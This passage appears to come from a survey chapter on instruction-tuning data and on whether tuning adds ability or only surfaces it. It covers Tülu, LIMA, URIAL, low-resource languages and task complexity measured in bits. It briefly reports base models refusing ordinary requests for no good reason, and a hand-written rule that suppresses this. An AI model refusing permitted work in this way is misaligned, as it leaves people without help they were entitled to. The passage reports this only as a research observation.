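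Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. These figures overstate the advantage of the demonstrations, because InstructGPT was also trained on preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues point to the choice of tasks. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison also favoured the demonstrations, because some of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did the test prompts. Contractors wrote other demonstration prompts to match uses that people had described when applying for access. The comparison is therefore good evidence for matching the data to the model's users, but weaker evidence that a person has to write the responses.

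### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues put their twelve datasets into the same chat template and tuned LLaMA 13B on each. The table shows most of the results. GSM tests school maths, and TyDiQA contains questions in 11 languages about a given passage. The AlpacaEval column shows the win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Tuning data | Average | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | Coding |
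|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 20.9 | 4.2 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 |
| Flan 2022 | 29.8 | 3.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 |
| Dolly 15k | 30.5 | 13.7 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 |
| OpenAssistant | 36.9 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 21.8 | 5.0 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 |
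| Unnatural Instructions | 26.9 | 8.4 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 |
| Alpaca | 29.0 | 21.9 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's responses | 37.6 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 |
| ShareGPT | 42.0 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| Human mixture | 39.2 | 35.0 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | 45.2 | 56.5 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 |

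ShareGPT contains chatbot conversations that users chose to share, so people wrote the prompts and models wrote the responses. The human mixture combines Flan 2022, Dolly 15k, OpenAssistant and a set of worked reasoning examples. The mixture in the last row adds ShareGPT and two versions of Alpaca, one with GPT-4's responses and one about programming. Wang and colleagues called the models they trained on this larger mixture Tülu.

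None of the datasets was best at everything. The research datasets gave the largest gains on MMLU but won almost no AlpacaEval comparisons, while OpenAssistant showed the opposite pattern. Tuning also made the model worse at some things it could already do. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard, which asked it to reason in steps, from 39.3 to 4.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model lost this ability because the data contained little or no worked reasoning. Training only on the dataset of worked reasoning raised the maths score to 40.0.

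The two versions of Alpaca give the cleanest comparison in the table because they use the same 52,002 instructions. Replacing the older model's responses with GPT-4's raised the average by almost nine points and the AlpacaEval score from 21.9 to 63.1. The new responses were also two and a half times as long. Training on the OpenAssistant volunteers' data gave far better results than training on the older model's responses, and almost as good as training on GPT-4's, with about a third fewer examples. So in 2023, whether generated data beat human data depended on which model generated it.

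AlpacaEval probably exaggerates these differences. Models that wrote longer and more varied answers tended to score higher, and across the tuned models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked 18 researchers and students to judge answers to 332 requests. These judges preferred the 7-billion-weight Tülu to a 65-billion-weight model trained on the human mixture. But when they rated each answer separately on whether it did what the request asked, with no significant errors or repetition, they found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Training on responses from GPT models seems to have made the small model's answers more appealing without making it more reliable than the large one.

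The choice of base model mattered about as much as the choice of data. Wang and colleagues trained four base models of about 7 billion weights on the full Tülu mixture:

| Base model | Tokens in pretraining | Average score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The range is 23.5 points, and the range between the worst and best data for LLaMA 13B is 24.3.

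The ranking of datasets may also change with the base model. When Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored almost 15 points lower on MMLU, with no examples in the prompt, than when they tuned it on Flan 2022. With LLaMA 13B, the gap was less than a point. The two experiments also used different amounts of data and different prompt formats, so the base model may not explain the whole change.

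### Human instructions with model-written responses

A person can write an instruction in seconds, but writing a good response can take much longer. Ma and colleagues therefore kept people's instructions and replaced the responses. They started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They removed those flagged as toxic, took the first message from each remaining conversation, and dropped duplicates.

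Their main alternative was Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes both the instruction and the response. Magpie gave an instruct model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and the model then wrote the user's message itself. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Base model | Best Magpie dataset | Human instructions, Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
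| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6.40 | 6.82 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 6.47 | 6.79 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 5.61 | 7.10 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 6.85 | 6.49 |

A plausible explanation for the OLMo result is that this Magpie dataset contains conversations with several turns, while Ma and colleagues' data has only single-turn ones. OLMo trained on human instructions scored higher than the Magpie-trained version on the first turn of the test, 7.50 to 7.16, but much lower on the second, 5.39 to 6.50.

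These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the instructions, because a 70-billion-weight Llama wrote that Magpie dataset, while the 405-billion-weight version wrote the responses to the human instructions. The human dataset was also about 50% larger. Two further tests on Llama 3.1 8B used the same teacher and the same number of pairs for both datasets. Human instructions scored higher in both, by 6.20 to 5.61 with Llama as the teacher and 49,052 pairs, and by 6.50 to 5.82 with Gemma as the teacher and 200,000 pairs.

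Part of the remaining gap could come from filtering. The researchers had a model score each response and kept the highest-rated 11% of pairs, which left 49,052. Still, the advantage is fairly consistent, and it makes sense that real users ask for things a model wouldn't generate.

The responses matter even more than the instructions. When Ma and colleagues trained the same base model on LMSYS-Chat-1M with its original responses, which 25 models had written by mid-2023, the model scored 4.10. Choosing the best response where there were several raised the score only to 4.15. Replacing the responses with new ones from Llama raised it to 6.82. An old collection of prompts can therefore be worth reusing whenever a better teacher model comes out. All these scores come from one 80-question test with a GPT-4 judge, and Ma and colleagues didn't test a dataset with only human-written responses.

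### More than 1,000 tuned models

Each comparison so far involves a handful of base models. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models, using ten English datasets and 12 base models made for English, Chinese or Japanese. The base models had about 7 to 9 billion weights. In most runs, they took 1,000 random examples from each dataset so that dataset size couldn't affect the comparison.

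Alpaca and UltraChat, which both have model-written responses, improved scores on most tests. LIMA's carefully chosen examples helped less. The three FLAN subsets made the models worse at most things, but not at Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge whose training questions are in one of the subsets. Maths data mainly helped with maths, while one of the programming datasets, Magicoder, also improved other skills.

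The best predictor of the gain was the perplexity of the data under the base model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the n tokens. The response "Paris." in the earlier example had a loss of about 1.54 before training, so its perplexity was about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

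Data with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity predicted the gains better than the length of the examples or the similarity of their content to the test. Harada and colleagues suggest that a model can make better use of text it can already predict fairly well. Comparing candidate datasets by perplexity takes little compute because it requires no training.

The finding fits the success of generated data, since language models tend to write text that other language models assign high probability. It may also help explain FLAN's poor results, if the base models assigned low probability to its templates and bare answers. But with only ten datasets, perplexity is hard to separate from other differences between them, such as writing style and the choice of tasks. The relationship also can't hold at the lowest perplexities, because if a base model predicted every token with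 certainty, the loss would be zero and training would change nothing.

Harada and colleagues also trained three of the base models on 20,000 examples and found no consistent gain over 1,000. Ma and colleagues got mixed results with larger datasets. With Llama's responses, the MT-Bench score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.20 with 49,052 pairs to 6.54 with 300,000 and 6.82 with all 453,055, although the smaller sets contained only the highest-rated pairs. With Gemma's responses, going from 200,000 pairs to about 454,000 lowered the score slightly. More data can evidently still help beyond 20,000 examples, but a developer has to test whether it does.

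The effect of a dataset also depended on the base model. Some models improved with almost any data, while others barely changed. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. A small trial on the developer's own base model is therefore more informative than a published ranking.

### Data for smaller languages

English has plenty of labelled datasets, strong teacher models and people willing to write. Most languages lack at least one of these. Aya's volunteers wrote or edited an average of about 3,100 pairs per language, with far fewer in some. A developer who needs more can translate English data, generate new data, or find text that native speakers have already written.

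Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *LUXINSTRUCT*, built instruction data from existing text for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. They found that GPT-4.1 mini understood the language well but couldn't reliably write it, so they had it pick out informative passages from the Luxembourgish Wikipedia and write an English instruction that each passage would answer. Other pairs came from news articles, where the task is to write a headline or an article, and from a dictionary with translations and example sentences. The dataset has 391,551 pairs with instructions in English, French or German and 145,793 with instructions in Luxembourgish.

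This method produces many natural responses, but it can only cover requests that existing text answers. LuxInstruct, for example, has just seven types of task. Its Wikipedia and dictionary parts have an open licence, but the news part can't be used commercially.

Philippy and colleagues argue that machine translation distorts idioms and cultural references. This isn't tested by their experiments, which varied the language of the instructions but kept the same Luxembourgish responses. They put four or eight instruction-response pairs in the prompt of a Gemma 3 model and had three AI judges score its answers to 50 new requests. With eight examples, the 27-billion-weight model scored 79.9 for fluency when the instructions were in English and 76.4 when they were in Luxembourgish. A model had written the Luxembourgish instructions, so their quality could explain the difference. The result suggests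 that instructions in the smaller language aren't essential, but it doesn't show how well a model would do after training on the data.

Generation can work even when the teacher is mediocre, provided that people check the results. Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025), in *InstructLR*, made 50,000 pairs in each of three West African languages: Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde. For Zarma, which has more than six million speakers, the process had four steps:

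1. Mistral 7B wrote instructions in French on 20 topics.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each instruction into Zarma and wrote a response, following rules on matters such as names and technical terms that have no Zarma equivalent.
3. A second Gemini model compared the drafts with 3,000 correct sentences, 20 grammar rules and a glossary. It corrected 2,535 drafts and flagged another 4,563 that it couldn't fix.
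4. Five native speakers reviewed these 7,098 drafts, about 1,400 each.

All 4,563 flagged drafts had a language error, most often poor fluency. Of the drafts the checker had corrected, 78% needed no further changes. Keita and colleagues report that the automatic filter cut the cost of making the data by 88%, close to the 86% of drafts that no person had to read. The saving is worthwhile only if the filter catches most errors, but people reviewed only the drafts it flagged, so their review can't show how many errors it missed. The reviewers also focused on grammar, spelling and fluency, so factual mistakes may remain.

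The researchers then compared this method with machine translation by tuning Llama 3.1 8B on each kind of data. In Zarma, the model scored 22.8 BLEU with the generated data and 13.5 with data translated from the same French instructions. That test favours the generated data, because the reference answers came from the same process as that data. Better evidence comes from native speakers, two for each language, who compared answers to 500 requests and preferred the model trained on generated data in 78% to 84% of cases.

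Translating only the instructions may work better than translating the responses too. Ma and colleagues translated their English instructions into Japanese and had Llama and Gemma write new responses in Japanese. All five base models they tuned became much better at following Japanese instructions. The models did well at creative writing, roleplay and science but poorly on questions that depend on Japanese culture, which is to be expected because the instructions came from English conversations.

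A developer with a larger budget can combine these methods. Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, adapted a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model to Slovene. The available Slovene text is about 40 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 4. The team therefore continued Gemma's pretraining on about 140 billion tokens of Slovene, English and related languages such as Croatian. They then instruction-tuned the model on more than 200,000 English and Slovene examples.

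The team also used instruction data in the continued pretraining. This included about 5 billion tokens of English data from Nvidia and 1.55 billion tokens from translating another part of that data into Slovene. Even at 2,000 tokens each, 200,000 later tuning examples would total only 400 million tokens, so the model probably saw most of its instruction data before the stage called instruction tuning.

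The finished model, GaMS3-12B, beat the original Gemma 3 of the same size on Slovene benchmarks, in translation from English, and in a public arena where people compare answers. In the arena it won more than 60% of its comparisons and performed about as well as GPT-4o. Vreš and colleagues had no Slovene preference data, so they replaced preference training with a second round of instruction tuning aimed at chat. GaMS3-12B also had extra pretraining, which they consider essential for learning about Slovene culture, so the comparison with Gemma doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction data.

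### What goes into open mixtures

The first Tülu mixture, from 2023, had about 491,000 examples, and 41% came from Flan 2022 and the set of worked reasoning examples. But the responses in these datasets are short, so they made up less than a tenth of the response tokens, while ShareGPT alone made up more than two thirds. If developers average the loss over all response tokens, a mixture like this trains the model mostly on the style of other chatbots.

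Later Ai2 recipes still combine human prompts with model-written responses. Ma and colleagues describe the data that Ai2 used to instruction-tune OLMo 2 as a mixture of recent datasets such as WildChat, which consists of real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. OLMo 2 scored 5.92 on MT-Bench with this official mixture and 6.49 with Ma and colleagues' data. The lower score doesn't make the official mixture worse overall, because a general model also needs skills that MT-Bench's 80 questions can't cover.

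Human-written responses can supply only a small part of the largest mixtures. According to Lambert, the data for Olmo 3's reasoning models has grown to about 20 billion tokens. OpenAssistant's responses average about 213 tokens, so a mixture of that size would need 94 million of them. At nine tasks per response, volunteers would have to complete almost 850 million tasks, over 1,300 times as many as they did for OpenAssistant.

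## Whether instruction tuning adds ability or makes it easier to reach

In 2022 OpenAI inferred that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, a developer needs only enough data to show a base model what kind of text to write, and a model that still fails at a task after a little tuning needs better pretraining. If instruction tuning also adds ability, more data should keep helping.

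It is hard to tell whether instruction tuning adds ability or makes existing ability easier to reach. If a model solves 10% of maths problems before tuning and 60% afterwards, it may have learned some maths, or it may have learned to stop rambling and write down the answer.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger version of OpenAI's idea in *LIMA*, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it knows to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

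LIMA is a LLaMA 65B model trained on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses, with about 750,000 tokens in total. Of the pairs, 750 came from websites where people answer questions, explain how to do things or write stories, and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the other 200. The requests were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the team had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

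Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. When the team trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA on up to 16 times as many examples from one website, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers didn't improve, but filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent turns in test conversations from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned this in pretraining.

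The results are good evidence that a small amount of data can produce a likeable assistant, but weaker evidence about ability. The test prompts came from Reddit and from the researchers themselves, and the judges only chose which response they preferred, so a model could do well on the test and still be bad at maths.

### The same next token, most of the time

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing base and instruct models token by token. They had an instruct model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the instruct model's next token.

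Across 1,000 prompts, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the chat version's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly matters of style, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. The words that carried the information were usually the base model's first choice. The two models differed less as an answer went on.

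Llama 2's chat version went through RLHF as well as instruction tuning, so comparing it with the base model doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. But Lin and colleagues found similar results for two instruct models tuned only with supervised training.

The comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is on its own, because at every position the base model continues an answer that the instruct model has begun. The tokens on which the two models disagree could also matter a great deal. If the models agreed on each token independently with probability 77.7%, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with chess. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could be very hard to work out which of the other 5% to change,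 and how.

Sometimes a few tokens account for most of the difference between a base model and a tuned one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights wrote most of each answer, and a few stylistic tokens such as "Sure" were added to steer it. These tokens narrowed the base model's range of likely continuations to roughly that of a tuned model.

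### URIAL

If instruction tuning mainly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL. It is 1,011 tokens long and consists of a general description of a helpful, honest assistant, followed by three requests with example answers. The answers begin by engaging with the question, give details in a numbered list where appropriate, and end with a friendly summary. One shows how to respond to a request for help with torturing a friend.

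OpenAI models rated answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, URIAL beat the official instruct models without changing any weights. Ouyang and colleagues' best prompt for GPT-3 had closed less than half of the gap with the tuned models, but GPT-3 was a weaker model, and the two studies judged results differently.

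The style of the examples mattered a lot. When the examples in the prompt had correct but plain answers, the smaller Llama 2 scored only 3.18. This supports the claim that the base model mostly lacks style, but it also suggests that the ratings depended heavily on style. Lin and colleagues accept that developers may still need to tune models for coding, maths and work as agents. The open models in their tests were weak at coding and maths, with or without URIAL.

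### Training on responses without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues removed even more of what instruction tuning seems to need. They trained base models on LIMA's responses with every instruction replaced by an empty string, so the data didn't show which request each response answered. They also trained models on pairs from a single narrow task. The table shows how often AlpacaEval's AI judge preferred each model to the same base model trained on the full LIMA pairs. Equally good models would each be preferred half the time.

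| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without the instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response-only tuning therefore achieved most of the effect of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses repeat the request, and rewriting those responses made almost no difference to OLMo's result, so repetition probably doesn't explain why response-only tuning worked.

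One explanation is that a base model already connects requests with suitable responses but gives all of those responses a low probability. A test of this compared the probability a model gave to an instruction's own response with the probability it gave to a response written for a different instruction. The base version of Llama 2 gave the right response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruct version did so 77.4% of the time. Training on responses would then make good responses more probable in general, and the model would already tend to rank the one that fits the instruction higher.

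Training on narrow tasks shows that a model can learn to answer requests without good example responses. A model trained only on poems answered a question about how US states got their names in ordinary prose. The maths-trained model also answered most requests normally, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions it was trained on. Only the chess-trained model kept producing chess games whatever the request.

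O'Neill and colleagues found that tuning on one task made models worse at following instructions. This is compatible with Hewitt's finding, because O'Neill's models already followed instructions well before the extra training, while Hewitt's base models started with very little of that ability.

Finally, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust Llama 2's probabilities, with no training at all:

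- Make the end of the response more likely as it gets longer.
- Raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens by a fixed amount. For instance, make "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model often used them to refuse for no good reason.
- Make any token that has already appeared in the response less likely.

For each possible next token, the program multiplies the base model's probability by a number set by the rules, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The adjusted model won 24.4% of its comparisons, and removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

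These experiments are strong evidence that a base model needs very little adjustment to give relevant answers. But a win rate of 24% is still poor, and the tests again measured preferences. The paper prints three answers from the rule-based model, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of them really good.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that these tests favour the hypothesis because they ask for things that need mostly a change of style. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on maths, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following, with up to 10,000 examples per task, and scored them on standard tests. The scores roughly followed a power law:

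Score = c × Dᵏ

where D is the number of examples and c and k are constants that depend on the model and the task. If k were 0.2, each doubling of the data would raise the score by about 15%. A power law like this can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but it fitted the range they tested. There was no sign that a few hundred examples exhausted what tuning could do.

They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as expected under the hypothesis, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the researchers added data.

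Another of their experiments casts doubt on the evidence from preference judgements. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the maths model 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24%. Because GPT-4o so strongly preferred the less accurate model, its preferences can't show that 1,000 general examples bring out everything a model learned in pretraining.

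Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning could add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, and trained the base model on a question and answer about each. It then answered 65% of the same questions correctly, up from 8%. On questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023, its score rose from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first practised multi-step questions scored 81% on the direct questions and 55% on the harder ones. The scores on the direct questions mostly reflect memorisation, but the gains on the harder ones show that the model could use some of the new facts.

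This is enough to reject the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which tuning adds no knowledge and a few examples are enough for any task. It doesn't show where the improvement in maths comes from. Practice could teach a model to reason, or to use the reasoning ability it already has more reliably, a possibility that Raghavendra and colleagues mention.

Later writers have taken both sides. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning was enough to match an early OpenAI reasoning model. It concludes that tuning only teaches a model to write out reasoning it can already do, and that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining didn't supply. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because a large amount of training might create an ability even if a small amount only reveals one. *What makes Reasoning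 Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models is stylistic, but suggests that this may be less true of reasoning.

### The length of the shortest program

This disagreement is partly about words. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", so critics and supporters could test different claims. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these words with the number of bits of extra information a model needs to do a task well.

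They define a task, T, by three things: its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule S that scores an output. For school maths, the inputs are problems written in English, and S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs x:

score(P) = average of S(x, P(x))

For school maths this is just the share of problems the program solves. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches it:

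C(T, δ) = length of the shortest P with score(P) ≥ δ

This is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version allows for a range of inputs and imperfect answers.

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably have to be very long, because it has to understand English and plan its calculations. A program that can use a pretrained model may need only a few lines. The researchers write θ for the model's weights and define a second complexity, for programs that get the weights free:

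C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest P that reaches δ with the help of θ

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest program that performs a task is 10 billion bits long without a model and 5,000 bits long with one. Nearly all the information needed for the task would then be in the model's weights.

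In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small, even at a high target score. The researchers don't set thresholds for "small" or "high" because they see no principled way to choose them. Instead, they measure how the score changes with the length of the program.

### Prompts, examples and adapters measured in bits

Nobody can calculate the exact length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, but any program that reaches it gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many Python programs and kept those that gave the best score for their length. They counted the script and any data it needed toward the length, but not the model or standard software libraries.

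The programs used three methods from the earlier debate:

- Some gave the model a prompt, as URIAL does.
- Some trained it on a number of examples, as LIMA does.
- Some added a set of LoRA weights, at 16 bits per weight or fewer.

The researchers used the model itself to compress prompts and examples into as few bits as possible. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a token with probability 0.001 takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the compressed length.

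The base models were Olmo 3, in versions with 32 billion and 7 billion weights, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. All came from the end of the main stage of pretraining, before mid-training. With a minimal prompt, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 solved 72.2%. The script for a prompting program takes up 3,704 bits. Most of the shortest programs were prompting programs, and if this one was too, its compressed prompt added only about 650 bits.

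For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. To reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the models needed much larger programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 24 terabytes of text used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and LoRA weights among the longest. The last improvements required the most bits. Raising the larger Olmo from 72.2% to 78.4% on GSM8K took roughly 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as many as the program that reached 72.2%.

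The researchers then compared models at different points in training. A version of Olmo 3 7B with random weights never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long the program, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to get its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training therefore cut the length needed by a factor of hundreds for maths and thousands for instruction following. The contrast was even larger for SmolLM3, which needed about 50 billion bits, or over 6 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score before post-training.

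Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, so it did more than make the old level of performance easier to reach.

The lengths in these comparisons are all upper bounds, because a cleverer programmer might find shorter programs. The researchers also have no good way to estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they can't measure how much information the model contains about it. They assume these tasks are complex, which is reasonable and is supported by the failure of the random weights.

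The effect of post-training is even less certain. The data used to post-train SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, so a short program may be enough afterwards partly because the developers had already trained the models for these tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the comparison with translation and textual entailment to separate the effect of this practice from that of the rest of post-training, but they plot the results without drawing a conclusion. The earlier model also seems to come from before mid-training, which for SmolLM3 added 3.2 trillion tokens. Some of the change that the paper attributes to post-training could have happened during mid-training.

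### What the new definition settles

The new measure shows that LIMA's results and Raghavendra's are compatible. A little information can produce most of the improvement, but the rest requires far more, so scores can jump after a few examples and still rise after thousands. The measure can also be used to compare arguments based on small datasets, small sets of weights and short prompts.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the new measure to answer another objection. Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning is not superficial, because training only a model's output layer did little to improve its maths. By that measure, training only the output layer is an inefficient method, since other programs are shorter and more accurate.

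The new hypothesis differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, who proposed that tuning teaches format and not ability. The new version concerns only how much information tuning has to add, and a short program could supply a missing rule of arithmetic as well as a style of answer. Without a cutoff for "small", the claim is also hard to refute.

Program length also doesn't account for running time. A short program can encode the rules of chess and search every possible game, so perfect chess has low complexity even without a pretrained model, but no computer could finish the search. Similarly, a few lines of code could make a model practise maths for months, and most people would say that it had learned something. A short program is therefore good evidence that a model was close to being able to do a task only if the program also runs quickly. A model can process a prompt of a few hundred bits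 quickly, which makes the GSM8K result the most convincing part of the case.

### Which layers change

Researchers have also looked inside the network for the effect of tuning. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions that had instruction tuning but no preference training, using Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2.

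Researchers gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model the same texts and measured how similarly each layer represented them, on a scale where 1 means the two layers arrange the texts in the same way. In the largest OLMo 2, similarity stayed above 0.98 for about the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. When the researchers did their own tuning, the weights in the final layers also changed the most. In the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, they moved about twice as far as those in the early layers.

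A model turns its internal results into a choice of token mostly in its last layers. If tuning mainly altered the form of the model's answers, we would expect large changes in those layers and small ones elsewhere.

However, the layers that change most are not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and applied LoRA only to some of them. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% when they trained a single middle block, against 28% with LoRA on the whole model. Training only the last block usually did badly, and in the smallest model it gave 13.5%, against 19% with LoRA on the whole model. If better maths were only a matter of output style, training the last block should have been enough.

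Zhao and colleagues also argue that the middle layers combine new knowledge with old, while the last layers overwrite what was there. The evidence for this is thin, because when they swapped blocks between base and tuned models, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.003, which is too little to show what any block does.

### Base models that already act on instructions

Base models now often have some training in following instructions before instruction tuning, but all this work compares them with instruct models as if they had none. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruct versions and found large differences between model families.

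Xu studied one habit, explaining things by analogy. Xu took each model's average activations for prompts that ask for an analogy and subtracted the average for prompts that ask for a technical explanation, which gave a direction associated with analogies. Xu found such a direction in every base model tested, then added it to the activations while the model answered an ordinary request. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for their analogies, fluency and whether they addressed the question. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three ratings at the best setting for each model.

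| Model | Base | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 |

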